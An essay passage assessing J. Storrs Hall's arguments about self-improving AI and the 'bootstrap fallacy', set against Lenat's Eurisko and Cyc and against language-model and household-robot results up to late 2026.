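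Other researchers could not check much of this for decades because Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code for both programs had turned up in a public archive of old Stanford files. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko with almost no changes, so someone could now measure whether and where it stalls.

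### The bootstrap fallacy

Because of such failures, some researchers rejected the belief that any learning machine could improve itself without limit, calling it the bootstrap fallacy. Hall asks whether a program above some level of ability could do so, and he calls that level "universality", by analogy with computers. Any computer above a quite modest level can compute whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. Universality is more than human-level intelligence, since people might build a machine as clever as themselves, and it might build another, without either being able to build a cleverer one. It also differs from speed, since a faster program may only reach the same limit sooner.

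Hall fairly presents the critics' strong case for doubting that a machine could improve itself without limit. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and cats even house-train their kittens, but every species has a clear limit to what it can learn. No chimpanzee will ever build a chimp-level AI. Humans learn fast as children, in well-defined phases such as the one for language, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. Since no known mind improves itself without limit, anyone who thinks a machine could do so has to show how. Fifty years of attempts had produced only programs that stalled, and Hall concedes that the experimental evidence so far favoured the critics.

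The critics also have a theoretical argument based on inductive bias. Suppose a learner has to predict whether an electrical device is on from the positions of two switches. It has seen that the device is off when both switches are off, and on when either switch alone is on. If both are on, a doorbell with two buttons rings, but a staircase light with two switches is off. The data fit both devices, so a learner without built-in assumptions has no basis for a prediction. A single perceptron will predict "on" after these three examples, because it can represent the doorbell but not the staircase light. For the same reason, it can never learn the staircase light.

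Critics conclude that a learner can be fast or general, but not both, and Eurisko's record fits this. Few of the most general heuristics Lenat gave it, such as generating candidates and testing each one, ever produced a useful result. But the argument applies only to a learner whose assumptions stay the same. A network with more layers can represent the staircase light, and the argument doesn't rule out a program that adds a layer when its predictions keep failing. Such a program would need a good way to choose among possible changes to itself, and AM and Eurisko had trouble with that choice.

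### Hall's case for universality

Hall offers several arguments on the other side. One is that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that can find any regularity in any string of symbols. Roughly, it considers every program that could have produced the symbols so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. In practice, though, a simple search soon becomes hopeless, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates.

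His argument from evolution is more interesting. Evolution also searches by changing what it already has, so by AM's example it should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, and Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as organisms get more complex. If researchers could find that technique, they might use it in software. Evolution's success is a good reason to doubt that every search must stall as AM did, though evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms to work with.

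Hall also compares modern humans with Neanderthals, who had larger brains but whose technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Human technology has changed so much that he thinks only a difference in kind can explain it, and a general, unlimited learning ability would explain it. Language or larger social groups might too, however, and Hall admits that nobody knows whether Neanderthals could speak.

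He relies most on the example of the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways and die, but the community goes on learning, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. It has mastered ideas, such as planets spinning through space, that contradict people's inborn sense of up and down. Hall also uses the community to answer the argument from inductive bias. Its members have different biases, so sooner or later somebody's bias suits the problem. His example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community, and he concludes that "the universality hypothesis is true."

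A machine that can run one artificial scientist at 1,000 times human speed has enough computing power for a community of them, because it can run 1,000 in turn at human speed and pass messages between them. But the scientists would have to differ, since 1,000 copies of one program would share its bias and get stuck in the same place. Hall doesn't say where the variety would come from. Human communities also replace their members, so the machine would have to keep producing newcomers who had not yet made up their minds.

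A scientific community also learns from the world through experiments, and faster thinking does not make crops grow faster or clinical trials finish sooner. Simulations help only up to a point. Lenat observed that a discovery program working with a Newtonian simulator might discover Newton's laws but not Einstein's.

The larger problem is that Hall assumes the human-level machine. AI researchers lacked a program that could learn like one good scientist, and his argument provides no method for writing one. A few centuries of scientific progress also cannot prove that there is no ceiling. Hall objects that his opponents generalise from the minds and programs they happen to know, but he generalises from science in much the same way. His argument does show that the limits of individual minds are poor evidence about the limits of a group, so the argument from animals is weaker than it seems.

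Hall accepts part of this. He writes that the average human mind may fall just below universality, and that a community of AIs at the level of research scientists must exist before unlimited self-improvement can begin. He supports the first claim with IQ figures, suggesting that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, but he admits in a footnote that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

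### VARIAC

Hall then tried to design a program with autogeny. *VARIAC* (Hall, 2008) describes the design, which he presented at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis that March. He compared existing learning programs to wind-up toys because they could learn only the kinds of things their designers had envisioned. He wanted VARIAC to change and add to its own workings, including the parts that did the learning, so that it would get better at learning over time. This was also roughly the plan for Eurisko, so the test would have been whether VARIAC could keep improving for longer than Eurisko had. Hall called VARIAC experimental, but he does not seem to have published any results from running it.

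Hall presented his next design in *The robotics path to AGI using Servo Stacks*, where he argued that the brain evolved to control a body and still consists largely of structures suited to controlling physical processes. He recommended building robots that develop step by step as animals did, partly because a robot has to cope with the real world, which makes it harder for its designers to fool themselves about how well it works.

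## Where Hall and his rivals disagree, and what AI since 2007 shows

Hall apparently published no measured results from his own designs, so the best tests of his ideas are the systems other people have built since 2007.

### Learned or hand-written knowledge

Hall and Lenat agreed that a machine would eventually have to learn for itself. Hall wanted to start with the ability to learn, but Lenat concluded from Eurisko's troubles that the machine needed knowledge first. The economist Robin Hanson, defending Cyc on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarised Lenat's lesson as "architecture is overrated", meaning that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson also quoted Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, who wrote in 1993 that sooner or later "someone has to bite the Content bullet" and supply that knowledge.

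Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed common-sense knowledge as a cure for brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail on problems their builders did not foresee. Lenat (1995) recalled that Cyc was supposed to have a "critical mass" of hand-entered facts by the mid-1990s and then begin learning more for itself, and that he had started out "knowing we had little chance of success". Around the time Hall's book came out, Lenat, in *Computers versus Common Sense*, still blamed AI's slow progress on computers' lack of millions of everyday facts. *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* likewise argued that AI probably had more than enough ideas, but that computers "do not know anything about us".

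Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts, because he thought programs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary writing. A commenter asked whether an AI might skip Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia and the open web, which is roughly what happened. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which learned by predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. People had written this text for each other, and nobody had to translate it into logic.

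Cyc's method lost, but Lenat's diagnosis holds up rather well. In 2026 the robot maker Figure compared two versions of its household robot's controller. Both had the same design and chore training data, but one had first learned from Index, a vast collection of recordings of human activity. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that this version succeeded in 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, and the other in 9%. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, removed general web data from the training of its π0.5 model. The robot still followed instructions about familiar things 86% of the time, but its rate for unfamiliar things fell from 94% to 80%. Both results suggest that a learner copes much better with novelty if it already knows a lot.

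But architecture matters too. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) measures how often HALO, a controller for humanoid robots, could sit down on a chair in simulated homes it had not seen. Training HALO in one simulated scene instead of 1,000 cut its success rate from 84% to 43%. Keeping all 1,000 scenes but replacing the method that generates its movements cut the rate to 19%.

Hand-written logic is still important in mathematics. Lean is a formal language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof. A learned system found the argument, and a hand-written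 program checked it. Formalist float does little harm here because a prime number, unlike a headlight, has no properties that its definition leaves out. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove.

Symbolic methods also survive where few people call them AI. Luger (2025), in *Current AI*, traces part of object-oriented programming to the semantic networks of the 1960s, and describes a NASA spacecraft controller that applied logical reasoning to blocked valves and disabled thrusters. Hand-written rules suit a propulsion system because engineers can list most of what matters in it, which is much harder to do for a kitchen.

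Researchers could test what remains of Lenat's claim by training two copies of a small language model on the same text, after teaching one of them Cyc's facts. If the copy taught the facts needed far less text to reach the same ability, hand-written knowledge might still be worth the effort of writing it. If the facts made little difference, Cyc's builders would have spent decades writing down what a model could learn from text anyway.

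### Ideas or computing power

In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), Hall argued that the hardware for AI was already affordable. The futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that a human-equivalent machine would need 10,000 teraops (trillions of operations per second), because he assumed that it would simulate the brain in detail. Moravec and others estimated a hundred to a thousand times less. Moravec assumed that programmers would reproduce what parts of the brain do, using whatever algorithms worked. Hall therefore used a range of 10 to 10,000 teraops and compared it with the computing power he expected money to buy.

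| Year | $1,000 buys | $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.001 teraops | 1 teraop |
| 2010 | 1 teraop | 1,000 teraops |
| 2020 | 1,000 teraops | 1,000,000 teraops |

Hall relied on the right-hand column because he thought a good artificial decision-maker would be worth at least a million dollars to a corporation. Thousandfold growth per decade means doubling about once a year, so on his curve a million dollars bought roughly $2^6 = 64$ teraops in 2006. That was enough for the cheaper kind of AI, and Hall concluded, "We only need to know how to program it."

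He soon became more cautious. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall equated human-level hardware with the world's top ten or so supercomputers, and warned that early programs would need more than the 10 to 100 teraops that might be enough for mature ones. In the Servo Stacks paper, he expected processing power to be a "substantial bottleneck", and was suspicious of any theory of the mind that happened to fit the computers available. In *A brief history of AI*, his post for the Foresight Institute, he wrote that the major part of the work that would lead to intelligent machines was the invention of the computer and all the work since then to make it powerful and manageable, rather than the small discipline of AI. This would be consistent with his 2006 article if the hardware work had been finished by then, but the Servo Stacks paper implies that it had not.

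GPT-3 shows what the 2006 estimate left out. The model has 175 billion weights, and each takes part in about two operations for every fragment of text the model produces. At ten fragments a second, running it takes about 3.5 teraops, which is less than Hall's lowest figure. (GPT-3 was also far less capable than a person.) But OpenAI used about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train it. On the machine that Hall expected a million dollars to buy in 2010, this would have taken

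$$\frac{3.14 \times 10^{23}}{10^{15}\ \text{per second}} \approx 3.14 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 10\ \text{years}$$

Even someone who knew exactly how to program GPT-3 in 2006 could not have trained it on a million-dollar machine in any reasonable time. Hall had estimated the computation needed to run a mind but left out what it would take to educate one. He followed Turing in treating education as the easy part. It may take few hours of teachers' time, but it takes a great deal of computation.

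The computer scientist Richard Sutton put computing power at the centre of AI's history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods of search and learning eventually work better because they can use more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton's account fits GPT-3 better than Hall's 2006 article does. It also explains why Hall could be right about the importance of learning but too early.

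But Hall's contemporaries lacked more than computing power. GPT-3 uses a network design called the transformer, which researchers published only in 2017, and HALO's results show how much a poor choice of method can hurt. To separate the two causes, researchers could train the networks of 2006 with today's hardware and data, and today's networks with the hardware of 2006. If the old designs nearly caught up, Hall's contemporaries mostly lacked computers, whereas impressive results from the new designs on old machines would mean they mostly lacked ideas.

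### Feedback and a body

Feedback is useful for steering a robot, and Hall thought a mind needs it for everything else too. In the Servo Stacks paper, he argued that evolution usually copies an existing structure and changes it slightly, so abstract thought should run on modified versions of the controllers that move the body.

His basic controller, which he calls a "sigma", works from stored cases. Suppose a robot's elbow is at 20 degrees, and a motor pulse of 5 units moves it to 30. The sigma stores the goal, the starting angle, the pulse and the change of 10 degrees as a case. Later the elbow is at 50 degrees and must reach 60. The sigma has no case that starts at 50, but it has one with a change of 10 degrees, so it tries a pulse of 5. If the robot is holding a heavy cup and the elbow stops at 57, the feedback shows a gap of 3 degrees, and the sigma searches for a case that will close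 it.

Hall stacked these controllers so that each one sets goals for the one below. The lowest deal with muscles and pressure on the skin, and higher ones with joint angles, footsteps, walking between rooms, serving coffee and entertaining guests. Language would work the same way. If the robot hears "Dutch the blue blog", its knowledge of words and of the blocks on the table feeds back into its hearing until it settles on "Touch the blue block". A sigma with too few cases would experiment, much as children play, and the robot would also imitate people. Hall planned to test this on the upper half of a humanoid, which was meant to match SHRDLU's abilities with real wooden blocks.

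AI since 2007 has shown that feedback does not require a body. The system that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis did so without one. Training a network does involve a kind of feedback, since every wrong prediction changes its weights, so Hall's emphasis on feedback looks better than his emphasis on robots. Progress may even go from mind to body, rather than from body to mind as he proposed. *LIVIN* (2026) tested AI models on 35 household tasks for a simulated humanoid in 30 cluttered homes. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in every category, while Ψ0, a model made for robots, completed no tasks without further training. Still, GPT-6 Astra completed only 24.4% of the tasks that involved grasping and placing things, compared with 61.9% of those that involved jointed objects.

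Hall's own test of general ability requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's house. He named it the Wozniak test, after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had said no robot would ever do this. In his Foresight Institute post *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Hall pointed out that a company that only wanted the coffee could build a coffeemaker into the robot, but the economical way to pass the test is to build a robot that can learn any similar chore. He guessed that a ten-year-old could pass in most homes after a week of practice.

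Robots improved quickly in 2026. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots had shown reasonable reliability in new homes only at folding laundry and tidying, and put cooking at an early research stage. Benjie Holson, who designed a set of household challenges for robots, told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest to take a year or more, but that robots did almost all of the challenges in three months. The robots that Physical Intelligence entered succeeded only about half the time, though, and the company did not show that the robot that opened a lock with a key could open a different lock.

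Figure's test in September 2026 came closer to Hall's conditions. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes how Figure's robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 homes around San Francisco where it had never been. Figure gave no credit for partial success, so a robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed, and so did one that needed a person to step in for safety. The 56% success rate is therefore impressive. But the robot had practised these three chores elsewhere, while Hall's robot has to work out most of the job when it arrives.

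Other robots are more reliable at narrower tasks. HALO succeeded in 91% of 360 trials in real places where it had not trained, on tasks such as sitting down and stepping sideways through a half-open door. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that a French company's robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with 99.5% success, at 68% of a human worker's pace. DeGeurin also reports that people in virtual-reality headsets remotely control some home robots during their chores, so a demonstration may not show what a robot can do on its own.

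Several robots can make coffee. TechSpot describes one called Memo making an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, and the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes another that copes with a busy kitchen. Edwards (2026) reported on 5 December 2026, in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, that a humanoid had cooked a burger and cleaned up afterwards in a single take. This goes well beyond the isolated cooking skills in Rivière and Denain's review, but the robot was cooking for its own company's founder, not for a stranger. A long task also gives a robot more chances to fail. If the Wozniak test has six stages and a robot completes each one 91% of the time, it will complete all six only $0.91^6 \approx 57\%$ of the time.

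A robot that passed would show that machines can have this sort of general ability, but not that general ability requires a body. To test whether it does, researchers would have to give one of two identical models extensive experience with a robot and compare the two models on mathematics, law and other subjects that involve no movement. Hall's theory predicts that the model with robot experience would do better.

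### Self-improvement

Hall's most important claim was that AI lacked autogeny. Today's systems can learn a great deal, but this is not autogeny, because people choose the network's design, its data and the rule that adjusts its weights. GPT-3 learned to translate, answer questions and write simple programs without redesigning its own training, so a system can become broadly capable without improving the way it learns.

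GPT-3 can also learn within a task. If someone shows it a few sentences that use an invented word, it will use the word correctly in a new one. This is more flexible than the garage perceptron with its fixed inputs. But GPT-3's weights don't change, so it won't remember the word in the next conversation. Hall wanted a machine that would keep what it learned and become a better learner as a result.

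AI systems that do AI research come closest to what he had in mind. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, but the model designed them and drew the conclusions. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is a large change from Eurisko, because Lenat had to do most of its redesigning himself.

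Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, according to *The News International*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building newer AI was a major factor in recent gains.

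*TasteVal* and the October report are compatible, because choosing experiments is only part of a laboratory's work. If that part accounts for a fifth of a project's cost and a model makes it 2.3 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 11%, since $0.8 + 0.2/2.3 \approx 0.89$. Hall expected something like this in 2007, when he argued that theories take time to develop and put into practice, and that any takeoff would be slower than people imagined.

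Researchers could test the bootstrap fallacy directly by letting each generation of a system change how the next one learns, while keeping the computing budget and human help constant. The critics would have a good case if the gains shrank with every generation, as AM's did, and Hall would have one if the gains stayed the same or grew for many generations.

### Hall's forecasts

Hall predicted in *Self-improving AI* that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He reasoned that automatic programming, which requires knowledge of the world, was one of the weakest parts of AI. Language models learned about both the world and programming from the same collections of text, which probably explains why they overcame this obstacle so quickly. They are also good at secretarial work. Rivière and Denain count thousands of self-driving trucks in mines, but these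 are specialised vehicles on private sites rather than general intelligences that can drive.

His forecasts of dates were better. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), Hall wrote that programs might easily begin to learn for themselves within a decade, and that Kurzweil was too conservative. Neural networks revived within that decade, although engineers still ran the training. In *Nanotech and AI*, a Foresight Institute post from about 2009, he put real AI "about a decade off". GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, was a large step in that direction but not a general intelligence.

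Hall was less successful at predicting where strong AI would appear. In 2006 he thought it would most likely appear in corporate management, followed by the military, because most other profitable uses needed only weaker programs. By late 2026 some of the clearest signs of it were in programming, mathematics and AI research itself.
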